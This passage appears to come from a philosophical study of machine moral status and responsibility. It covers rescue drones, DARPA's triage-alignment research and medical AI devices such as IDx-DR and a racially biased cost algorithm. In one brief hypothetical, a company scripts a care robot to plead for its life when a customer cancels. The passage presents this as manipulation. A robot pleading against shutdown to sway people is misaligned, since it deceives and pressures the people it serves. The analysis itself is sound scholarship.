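If Ruth can judge the robot for betraying her, we might ask whether she could also wrong it by switching it off. On what the philosopher Steve Torrance calls the organic view, the two kinds of status are connected, and a machine has neither. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, examines Torrance's defence of this view, which Torrance favours but admits may be wrong. The argument is roughly this:

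1. A moral agent must be able to identify with the experiences of others when it decides what to do.
2. Only a sentient being, one that has experiences itself, can do this.
3. Sentient beings are moral patients.
4. So only moral patients can be moral agents.
5. Only organisms, which maintain themselves and have a drive to survive, are sentient.
6. So machines are neither moral agents nor moral patients.

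The first two steps resemble Véliz's argument that only a being with feelings can respond to moral reasons. The fifth step adds a claim about biology, although it would allow for an organism made in a laboratory.

Tollon objects to the fifth step because plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, and it is implausible that they have experiences. This shows that self-maintenance isn't enough for sentience, but the organic view only requires it to be necessary. His better objection is that Torrance gives no reason why sentience could not arise in some other way, such as through programming.

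Like Gunkel, Tollon argues that we can't use sentience to decide who has moral status because we can't verify it. He adds that our guesses about it are biased. Fish use tools, cooperate and reconcile, but people rarely give them the moral concern they give mammals, partly because fish have no facial expressions we recognise.

The example of fish is a problem for Tollon's own argument. If research on fish behaviour can correct our intuitions, we can get evidence about sentience even though we can't get proof.

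Tollon's more important claim is that a moral agent need not be a moral patient. He defends a functionalist account of agency similar to Floridi and Sanders's, but goes further than they do in thinking that a machine could be morally responsible even if it could not appreciate being punished. He expects machines to become moral agents well before there is a good case that they are patients.

Whether he is right depends mainly on the first two steps of the organic argument. If agents must share in other people's feelings, then agency requires sentience, and patienthood comes with it. If it is enough to detect that Ruth is dizzy and give this proper weight, a robot could do wrong by sending the message even though nobody could wrong the robot. Behdadi and Munthe point out that some moral theories make moral agency itself a ground for moral consideration, so any machine that was an agent would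 also be a patient. That is hard to accept if nothing can go well or badly for the machine.

On the relational view, moral consideration and moral responsibility are easy to separate, because people can grant a machine one without the other. The participants who hesitated to switch off Bartneck's robot need not have thought it was responsible for anything.

### Mistakes and masks

The obvious objection to the relational view is that people make mistakes about machines, and designers can cause these mistakes deliberately. Coeckelbergh himself says that designers can give a robot whatever "mask" they want and will probably choose one that resembles us or our infants. Suppose the company that makes Ruth's robot programs it to plead for its life whenever a customer tries to cancel the subscription. If standing arises in relationships, the company seems able to give its product moral standing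 by writing a few lines of dialogue. It could also avoid blame by making the robot appear to have decided for itself to contact Ruth's son.

People can also withhold moral standing by mistake. If Tollon is right, they do this to fish. They have done it to other people too. Gunkel quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone on the slaves, women and foreigners whom societies have defined as less than human. If a society's practices determine who has moral standing, it is hard to explain why these societies were wrong.

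Gunkel accepts that his view is a kind of relativism but denies that it makes every standard acceptable. He takes from Robert Scott the idea that people have to establish their standards together and keep renewing them. He also argues that human-centred criteria for moral standing have helped people exclude other human beings. Coeckelbergh replies that some ascriptions are better than others. He thinks we can imagine another's situation more or less adequately and should ascribe responsibility in proportion to the features something appears to have.

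These replies deal with the pleading robot fairly well. Once Ruth's son learns about the script, the plea will look like a sales technique, and his new impression will be better than the old one because he knows more. But Coeckelbergh also says that if designers create the illusion of moral agency, people are justified in holding the machine virtually responsible. He can therefore criticise a clumsy illusion more easily than a perfect one. His best defence is probably that the designers remain just as responsible when people also blame the machine.

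The replies are less successful with slavery. A society can renew its standards cooperatively and still give its slaves no say. Gunkel could answer that the slaves should have had a say, but he would then need a reason that does not come from the society's own practices. The obvious reason is that slaves can suffer and reason like anyone else, which is a claim about their properties. The relational view seems best as an account of how people come to recognise moral status, and perhaps of how to behave when they are unsure about another mind. It is less plausible as an account of what gives anything moral status.

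### Whether to build artificial moral agents

If designers have this much influence, it matters whether they should build machines that reason about morality at all. The best-known critics of building them are van Wynsberghe and Robbins. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) defines an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety, without human input at the time. The paper rejects the usual reasons for building one and recommends making machines safe and reliable instead.

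One of those reasons is that artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots will increasingly work in places such as hospitals. As Sison and Redín report, van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a therapy dog also works in morally charged situations, but nobody asks it to make ethical decisions about care. An AI system called Corti analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but it only advises the operator. Another reason is that moral reasoning would stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a sensor is what stops a lift door from closing on people, and that if the potential for harm were enough, even a toaster would have to be a moral agent.

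Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster but think that some machines need more than safety. A robot that is merely safe won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't rescue someone who falls in. A robotic triage nurse may have to choose between two patients. Safety can also conflict with other values, as in their example of a patient who refuses medicine. A robot built only for safety might make sure that the patient always takes it. They prefer a system such as EthEl, developed by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, which weighs the potential harm against respect for the patient's autonomy. Formosa and Ryan want machines to take over such decisions only when leaving them to people would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

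Sison and Redín reply that machines face these choices only if people let them, and that the law could require a person to be involved. They add that having artificial moral agents would not oblige anyone to use them, just as the existence of landmines doesn't oblige governments to lay them. This is a good answer to the claim of inevitability, but it doesn't show that involving a person is always better, since there may be no time to do so when a driverless car is about to crash.

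The robot usually has plenty of time to ask a person whether to report that Ruth has refused her medicine, but asking her son or a nurse would itself reveal the refusal. It would be simpler for someone to ask Ruth in advance whom the robot may tell and in what circumstances, and to program it accordingly. The robot would then respect her autonomy by following a fixed rule, which supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins. The rule might fail if Ruth were unusually confused one night and refused a drug that nobody had discussed with her. Formosa and Ryan's case is stronger there, provided the robot would handle the situation better than a nurse on the telephone.

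Part of this dispute is about definitions. In a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) use "artificial moral agent" for both implicit and explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense. On that definition, a lift door with a sensor might already be an artificial moral agent, and both sides want lift doors to have sensors.

A more substantial disagreement is about responsibility. Sison and Redín ask what anyone gains by giving moral decisions to machines that can't take responsibility for them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it, and that regulations can assign responsibility for a robot similarly. They also accept that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making those decisions, which they see as a reason for particular caution in care work. Coeckelbergh's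 point about masks adds another reason for caution. The better Ruth's robot can argue about right and wrong, the more likely she is to blame it for the message, and the less likely she may be to ask who decided that it could contact her son.

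## Whether a good outcome makes a good decision: search and rescue

Ruth's care robot had time to ask somebody before it contacted her son. After a flood or an earthquake, a rescue robot may have no time to ask and no working radio, so it may have to choose for itself. Rescue is also a useful test of whether a good outcome makes a decision good, because nearly everyone agrees that a good outcome is one in which the people in danger survive.

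### What rescue robots decide

The first reported use of rescue robots at a disaster was in 2001, at the World Trade Center in New York. Since then, rescuers have used them after earthquakes, mine accidents and building collapses. The robots map places too dangerous for people, carry sensors and sometimes move rubble. Human operators control most of them, although semi-autonomous robots that need less detailed steering have become more common.

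Engineers are now also automating part of casualty assessment. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes ATRACT, a British research project to develop a drone that uses heat and video cameras to find injured soldiers and also measures their vital signs, so that medics can decide more quickly whom to treat first. The US military's research agency, DARPA, runs a Triage Challenge in which teams compete to detect signs of injury and predict who will need life-saving treatment. It planned the final event for 2026. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) presents software from the challenge's field trials. Its developers want it to support expert responders, not replace human judgement in critical care.

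In systems like these, the machine finds and assesses people and a person decides whom to help, but the machine can also influence that decision. The robotics researchers Amigoni and Schiaffonati point out that a search robot may decide the order in which it reports victims to the rescuers. If a medic has time to reach three casualties and her screen lists eleven, the order of the list largely determines whom she helps.

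### What researchers have asked about rescue robots

Few researchers have studied the ethics of these machines. For a scoping review published in 2021, reviewers searched five academic databases for work on ethics and "rescue robots" or "disaster robots". Of the 429 results, only six papers met their criteria, none from before 2008. The six papers raised seven concerns: fairness, false expectations, the replacement of human workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Fairness came up most often, in four papers.

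Only one of the six papers examined deployed robots, and one of its two cases took place in a highly controlled setting. The other five relied mainly on imagined scenarios, simulations or the views of people involved in rescue. The review probably missed some relevant work, since it covered only peer-reviewed papers in English and its search terms could miss papers that mentioned only drones.

One of the six was *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, by Harbers and colleagues (2017). As part of a European research project called TRADR, they ran workshops with rescue workers to find out which values mattered to the workers and where those values conflicted. One conflict was between the safety of rescuers and the care of victims. A robot can go into a burning building in place of a firefighter, but medical staff may then find it harder to assess a victim or give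 advice. The robot may also frighten someone lying injured and alone under rubble.

Harbers and colleagues also worried that people would misjudge what robots can do. Rescuers may send a robot on a task it isn't suited to if they expect too much of it, or leave a useful robot unused if they expect too little. They thought privacy was easier to deal with, because the benefits of collecting information in an emergency usually outweigh the harm, provided that only professional rescue organisations see the information and use it only for rescue.

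Workshops are a good way to learn what rescue workers care about, but they can't establish how often a robot will leave the wrong person behind or what makes someone the wrong person to leave.

### One drone and two sites

The flood drone with the broken radio link makes this second problem more precise. Suppose its software now uses all its sensors to estimate each person's chance of being alive. The estimate is 0.9 for the one old man at the farmhouse and 0.3 for each of the four people in the block of flats. The drone can reach only one site. It saves anyone it finds alive there, and nobody at the other site survives.

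The expected number of lives saved is the number of people at a site multiplied by each person's chance:

- Farmhouse: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Flats: 4 × 0.3 = 1.2

A drone that maximises expected lives saved therefore flies to the flats. The probability that it finds nobody alive there is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, if the four people's chances are independent, and 0.7 if they are all in one room and will live or die together. The expected number of lives saved is 1.2 in both cases, so a drone that uses only this number will treat them the same.

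A rescue service might not want to ignore the risk of saving no one. The farmhouse offers a 0.9 chance of saving at least one person, while the flats offer 0.76 if the four people's chances are independent and only 0.3 if they either all survive or all die. If the service cares most about saving at least one person, it should prefer the farmhouse.

The ranking also depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong. The flats rank higher only if each resident's chance is above 0.225, because four times that chance must exceed 0.9. If the true figure is 0.2 and a faulty sensor makes it look like 0.3, the drone goes to the wrong site even by its own standard.

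### Judging by the result

Suppose the drone flies to the flats and finds four bodies, and the old man drowns at the farmhouse. The result is bad, but that alone doesn't seem to make the decision bad. If the four residents live or die together, and the old man's fate is independent of theirs, there is a 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 chance that they are dead and he is alive, so flying to the flats would turn out worse than flying to the farmhouse nearly two times in three. But over a hundred such floods, always flying to the flats would save about 120 people, while always flying to the farmhouse would save about 90.

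Someone who judges each decision by its result would have to say that a drone following the better policy usually decides wrongly. She would also have to praise a drone that chose sites in alphabetical order and happened to save four people. Philosophers call the effect of chance on an action's result "outcome luck", and the effect is large in this example.

All four views of machine agency can accept that the result was bad. Only Floridi and Sanders's theory could support a moral verdict on the drone itself, by using lives lost as the input to the threshold function, and only if the drone were adaptive. Johnson would respond to the deaths by examining what the engineers and the rescue service did, and would find little to criticise if they had chosen a sensible policy and been unlucky. For Véliz, the drone did harm without doing wrong, as a hurricane does. Coeckelbergh could allow the old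 man's family to blame the drone if it appeared to them to have chosen freely, but a drone that compares two numbers probably wouldn't appear that way.

### Judging by the expected result

The flats were the better choice given the drone's estimates. This verdict doesn't change when rescuers find the bodies, because it depends only on the information available to the drone at the time. If the estimates were sound, that information is a much better basis for judging a single flight than the result.

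Johnson can easily accept the verdict as one on people, because the rescue service decided in advance to maximise expected lives saved and the engineers decided how to estimate them. Floridi and Sanders can accept it as a verdict on the drone if they include its estimates among the observables, although someone who watched only the flight would not see those estimates. Purves and colleagues could say, as they did about driverless cars, that one movement has a better expected outcome than the other, without saying that the machine decided rightly. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's view neither supports the verdict nor conflicts with it.

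Judging a decision by expected lives saved involves moral assumptions. The measure counts a child and a ninety-year-old equally, and it treats a certain rescue of one person as being as good as a one in four chance of rescuing four. People can reasonably reject either assumption. The drone applies both without being able to reject them, and its calculation gives the same result whether or not anyone has considered them.

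### Judging by fairness

The old man could complain that the drone gave him no chance at all, although he was the person most likely to be alive, simply because he lived alone. One response is to let the drone choose at random. With an even lottery, the expected number of lives saved is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.05.

Tossing a coin saves 0.15 fewer lives in expectation than always going to the flats, but it gives everyone some chance of rescue. Those chances aren't equal, because the old man's is 0.45 and each resident's is only 0.15. To make them equal, the drone would have to go to the flats three times out of four. Each of the five people would then have a 0.225 chance of rescue (the match with the break-even figure above is a coincidence), and the expected number saved would be 1.125. In this example, this lottery also saves more people in expectation than tossing a coin.

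A resident of the flats could still object that any lottery reduces her already small chance of rescue for the sake of a principle. Another idea of fairness, common in disaster ethics, is to give priority to those most at risk. This doesn't help choose between the sites, because anyone still alive at either one will die unless the drone comes.

Unfairness can also build up over many flights, even if no single flight looks unfair and nobody intended it. Brandão and colleagues describe a drone that searches for disaster victims and returns to a base in the city centre to recharge. If mostly students live in the centre, the drone will mostly find young people, who are more likely to survive anyway, and will reach older people in the outskirts later. It might find as many people as possible and still leave those in the greatest danger until last.

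Johnson's and Brey's accounts explain this case well. In Brey's terms, the position of the base is an accidental negative factor, and the people who chose it can move it. Floridi and Sanders could include fairness in the threshold function, for example by measuring the worst-off person's chance of rescue, but people would have to make that choice too. Purves and colleagues, Stahl, and Véliz can all call the policy unfair without saying that the drone treats anyone unfairly. Behdadi and Munthe's approach suggests asking whether a town should let a drone take part in such choices at all. Residents could discuss this, and whether they would want a lottery, before a flood, when nobody knows which site they would be at.

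### Judging by the reasons used

Another drone, programmed always to fly to the largest building, would also have gone to the flats, with the same result, but the match would have been a coincidence. If each resident's chance had been 0.2, the drone that estimates lives saved would have gone to the farmhouse instead, while the other would still have flown to the flats.

All four views can recognise that this difference in procedure matters. Floridi and Sanders can't use it to judge the two drones differently at a level of abstraction that covers only this flight, but they could at one that covers many flights with different estimates. Johnson would ask why the engineers used the size of the building. Perhaps they were in a hurry, or perhaps large buildings do hold more survivors in most floods.

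People who think a moral decision requires understanding would say that neither drone did the right thing for the right reason. One responded to a better number than the other, but neither grasped that the people in the flats might drown. People who hold this view can still say that the rescue service ought to buy the drone with the better number. Coeckelbergh would also consider how the drones appear to people. A drone that explained over a loudspeaker why it had to leave might seem to have weighed the old man's life, even if it had just chosen the largest building. That is a good reason not to infer how a drone decided from what it announces.

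### Why real missions rarely settle the matter

The example is unrealistic in one important way, because the chances are known. After a real flood, a rescue service knows mainly what the drone found at the site it visited. If the drone saves two people from the flats, people will be pleased with its choice, but nobody will know what would have happened if it had gone to the farmhouse. Rescuers who find the old man's body two days later may be unable to tell whether he was still alive when the drone flew past.

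This can hide errors in the software for a long time. Suppose it underestimates survivors in stone houses because thick walls block the heat camera. It will tend to avoid stone houses, so it will collect little evidence that its estimates are too low. Its record at the sites it does visit may be excellent. The service could sometimes choose the site with the lower estimate to check the software's accuracy, but it would expect to save fewer people on those flights. A lottery would have the practical advantage of providing some information about the software's accuracy as a side effect.

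Even people who agree on every fact about a drone's missions could disagree about which ones went well if they have different values. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, doctors explained how they make triage decisions. Several said that parts of the decision went beyond official checklists and depended on experience. Some named maximising utility as a goal, while others added that the patients who need care most urgently should have priority.

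There are also too few cases. A wrongful abandonment occurs when the drone leaves someone it should have gone to. Suppose a rescue service reviews 30 missions and finds none. If the true rate is *p* and the missions are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 9.5%. So at the usual standard of 95% confidence, the service can rule out only rates above roughly one mission in ten. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would need 299 missions without a case. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would recognise a wrongful abandonment, which is doubtful if nobody saw the other site.

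Training exercises avoid part of this problem because the organisers know where the volunteers are hiding. Mott and Williams, in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed search team members who work with dogs, and the themes included the value of training and how teams deal with uncertainty. Simulations go further, since a researcher can run the same flood twice and send the drone to a different site each time. But people decide what a simulation includes, and if they forget the stone walls, it will not reveal the fault. Amigoni and Schiaffonati recommend introducing rescue robots gradually, so that people can monitor them in real conditions and change the design. That seems sensible, although evidence about choices between sites would arrive slowly.

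### Comparing machines with people who disagree

If nobody can compare a machine's choice with the right answer, we can instead compare it with the choices of people we trust. A DARPA programme called In the Moment takes this approach, and began with decisions about treating casualties on the battlefield. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls a decision difficult if it has no right answer, if people with a good record of making such decisions would disagree, and if whoever has to choose is short of time, unsure of the facts and torn between values. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's long-term goal of algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning that no person supervises the decision. According to DARPA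 in 2023, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, also expected versions that people could override.

The method comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends in a scan, so researchers ask many of them to draw the boundary and check whether an algorithm's boundary falls within their range. In the Moment does something similar with priorities. Researchers give trusted people a series of triage scenarios and use their answers to measure attributes, such as how much risk each person accepts. The researchers also give an algorithm the same scenarios and compare its answers with the distribution of human answers.

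The algorithms in much of this work are language models. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024) presents triage scenarios with several possible answers, each labelled high or low on some attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) lists the six attributes in this dataset: focus on protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. The software described in *ALIGN* changes a model's priorities through instructions in the prompt, for instance to give moral desert a high weight, so the same model can imitate medics with quite different values.

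DARPA planned to test the result with a blind comparison. Triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned algorithm, from an unaligned one and from a human professional, without knowing which was which, and would say to whom they would delegate. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military participants, most of them probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers measured four attributes:

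- how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- how far someone prioritises patients from their own military unit
- how far someone puts their own safety first
- whether someone prefers to search for more casualties or to stay and treat those already found

Participants then rated systems whose decisions matched their own priorities to different degrees. When they had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned system, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Alignment was much more weakly related to ratings of trust, with a correlation of about 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in trust. So alignment seems to matter when people compare two systems, but their trust in a system must depend mostly on other things. Two of the researchers work for Kitware, a company that builds decision software for the programme, so an independent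 replication would be valuable.

Smith and colleagues tested 263 civilians with no medical training as part of the same programme. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations increased trust most when the participant already agreed with the AI. This is slightly worrying, because explanations should be most useful when they help people see that they or the machine might be wrong.

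British scientists ran similar trials in October 2025, using desktop exercises and virtual reality. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, medics reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. The announcement includes no results.

### Why matching a person is not enough

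Turek (2024) explains that the programme uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The experiments measure this fairly directly. But DARPA also wrote in 2024 that it wanted AI that people would be "willing to trust" without being foolish to do so, and willingness to trust a machine is weak evidence that doing so is wise. A medic who always treats her own unit first may happily delegate to a machine that does the same, even though the wounded stranger who has to wait had no part in choosing the medic or the machine.

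The comparison with medical imaging also fails. An organ has a real edge, so radiologists' drawings probably scatter around it, and a boundary in the middle of them is probably close to the truth. If difficult triage decisions have no right answer, the experts' choices have nothing to scatter around, and a machine within their range has only made a choice that some expert would make. If there is a right answer, and experts disagree because some of them are mistaken, the machine may have matched the mistaken ones. In the flood, if twelve of twenty rescue coordinators would send the drone to the flats and the other eight would send it to the farmhouse, either choice is within the experts' range.

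A machine can go wrong even if its values match ours perfectly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate to a machine depends on how well its values match one's own, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. A drone with exactly the same priorities as the best coordinator could still fly to the wrong site because its heat camera has fogged up. It also cannot borrow a boat to reach the farmhouse, as the coordinator might have done.

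The programme has a reasonable defence. In many emergencies several choices are acceptable, and a machine that imitates a careful medic is more likely to make one of them than a machine that follows no one's priorities. The programme also makes the medic's priorities explicit, so that others can inspect and reject them. When a tired medic works at night, nobody may ever find out why she treated one soldier before another.

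Medics seem to treat some priorities as unacceptable and others as a matter of taste. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group. If only similarity mattered to them, they should have minded both differences. They seem to have been judging whether the colleague's priorities were acceptable for a medic, which a score for how closely a machine matches a person doesn't measure. Keswani and colleagues want AI to reason more like its users, but they accept that such a match is not sufficient to justify using AI in medical triage or military decisions.

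Choosing whom the algorithm should match is a moral decision, and people make it before the emergency. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* raises the worry that culpability becomes unclear when a triage algorithm's decision leads to a death, and notes that families want to know that whoever was responsible did their best or feels regret. An aligned algorithm cannot give them that assurance. But people selected the medic whose priorities it copies and decided that it could act without supervision, so the family would at least know whom to ask.

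## Whether performance figures reveal moral faults: healthcare devices

A rescue service may never learn whether its drone chose the right site. Hospitals have much better evidence about their machines because they test thousands of patients for the same disease and can often find out later who had it. A medical device can therefore come with impressive accuracy figures, but those figures alone don't show that it treats its patients well.

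### Screening eyes without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software recommends referral to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, and another test in a year if it doesn't.

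The clinic lets the software decide whom to refer, and nobody has to review the result before the patient hears it. Specialists later examine the patients it refers and can correct false alarms, but nobody examines the patients it clears, at least until their next test. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's results when clinics use it as intended. The clinic is still responsible for its own duties, such as arranging the referral.

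Most of the evidence comes from a pivotal trial, the main study a manufacturer gives a regulator to show that a device works. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Experts at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and 819 people had usable results from both the software and the experts. The trial measured two main things:

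- **Sensitivity**, the share of sick people the device finds. It found 173 of 198, or 87%.
- **Specificity**, the share of healthy people it clears. It cleared 556 of 621, or 90%.

So the software missed 25 people who had the disease and referred 65 who didn't need it.

The current performance of such devices is harder to judge, because clinics that use them normally have no expert grading to compare them with. Lee and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, using images from almost 24,000 US veterans. The seven systems, which the study did not identify individually, had sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%.

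Accuracy can also understate a device's value. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 164 young people with diabetes were randomly assigned either to be tested by the software at their diabetes clinic or to be referred to an eye doctor as usual. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. When most patients never visit the eye doctor, a device that tests everyone but misses one case in eight will find far more disease than a doctor who misses none.

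### The choices behind a cut-off

Such software typically converts the photographs into a score, and its makers choose the cut-off above which a score counts as disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people tested have retinopathy. At one cut-off, the software detects 87 of the 100 and refers 90 healthy people to a specialist. At a lower cut-off, it detects 95 but refers 225 healthy people. Lowering the cut-off therefore adds about 17 needless referrals for each extra case detected.

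No further measurement of the software can show which cut-off is better. If the specialist works across the street, protecting one person's sight may justify 17 wasted afternoons. If the specialist is three hours away and has a long waiting list, needless referrals will also delay treatment for people who are going blind. Before anyone had their eyes photographed, Abràmoff and colleagues set trial goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which reflected a judgement about how many missed cases are acceptable.

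A screening device's measured accuracy also depends on what people decide to count as disease. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (van der Heijden et al., 2018) compared the software's results with experts' grades under two standard classifications. The same software, run on the same photographs, had a sensitivity of 91% under one classification and 68% under the other.

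People make these choices, as Johnson would point out, and a clinic that buys the device accepts them for its patients. That is not wrong in itself, since a doctor who reads the photographs also needs some idea of when to refer. But a doctor who knows that a borderline patient rarely keeps appointments can refer him sooner, while the software applies the same cut-off to everyone.

### A good average and a badly served group

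Suppose a screening device finds 92% of the sick patients in one group but only 72% in another, perhaps because its training photographs included few eyes like theirs. If the first group has 80 sick patients and the second has 20, the overall sensitivity is

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 72% = 73.6% + 14.4% = 88%.

This is slightly better than IDx-DR's result in its trial and would meet that trial's goal. But if the device then screens ten times as many people, it will miss 64 of the 800 sick patients in the first group and 56 of the 200 in the second. The second group has a fifth of the sick patients but nearly half of the missed cases. The overall figure also depends on who is in the trial. If the groups were the same size, the overall figure would drop to 82%, even though the device had not changed.

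Reporting each group separately helps, but doing it properly requires enough sick people in each group. With only 20, an observed sensitivity of about 72% is compatible with a true sensitivity of roughly 50% to 87%, at 95% confidence. The trial's organisers would have reason to worry about the second group, but they couldn't be sure that the device served it worse. They would also have to choose the right groups in advance, and the people whom a device serves badly may share a characteristic that nobody recorded.

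A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared its readings with blood tests. Among patients whose oximeter showed an apparently safe level of 92% to 96%, blood tests found dangerously low oxygen in about 12% of Black patients and 4% of white patients. A ventilator that adjusts the oxygen supply according to such readings could give some Black patients too little, even if its software worked perfectly.

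Someone who finds such a gap still has to decide what to do about it. The makers of the screening device could lower the cut-off for the second group, but more healthy people in that group would get needless referrals. They could collect more photographs, but that would delay the device for everyone, including the people it already works well for.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Separate performance figures for each racial group would not have exposed the best-known fault in a healthcare algorithm. Many US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra help, such as nursing support and more appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied this algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

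Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on past insurance claims, and did not use race. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored in roughly the top 3%, and asked doctors about a larger group below that. The researchers compared each patient's score with how much their care later cost and how ill they were.

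The score predicted cost well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the threshold for automatic consideration, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their costs were similar because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care is one likely reason. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital treated it as a sign that Black patients needed less care.

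Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that 17.7% of the patients whom the algorithm selected automatically were Black, and that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had had an equal chance of selection. They also trained experimental versions on similar data. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm was trained to predict total cost, and 27% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

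The fault therefore lay in the choice of target. Cost is easy to measure and sick people tend to cost more, so it probably seemed a reasonable substitute for need. But nobody could have found the problem by checking how accurately the algorithm predicted cost, even separately for Black and white patients. Predicting cost more accurately might have made no difference, or made things worse. The researchers found the fault because they compared the scores with something the algorithm was not designed to predict.

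On Johnson's view this is a clear case, since people chose the target and other people chose to use the score as a measure of need. Stahl and Véliz could add that a nurse choosing patients for the programme would know what it was for, and so might have wondered why such a sick man had such a low score. That seems right, although the hospital's doctors presumably saw some of these patients and nobody noticed the pattern. It becomes obvious only when someone compares thousands of cases, which computers are good at.

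The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the gap in chronic conditions by 84%. New York's health and insurance regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues reported similar faults in other healthcare algorithms and recommended that an organisation write down what each of its algorithms ought to predict and compare this with what the algorithm actually predicts.

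A US federal rule issued in 2024 forbids hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs. The algorithm in this study did not use race, so a hospital could search carefully for such inputs and still miss the algorithm. The general ban would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

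### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

IDx-DR had to go through a trial before its makers could sell it. In January 2026, Utah launched a less conventional test by waiving its rules on who may prescribe, so that a chatbot called Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a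 national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards.
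3. After that, there is a monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals.

About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So a doctor was still approving the decisions that Utah plans to delegate, and the results so far reflect the software and the doctor working together.

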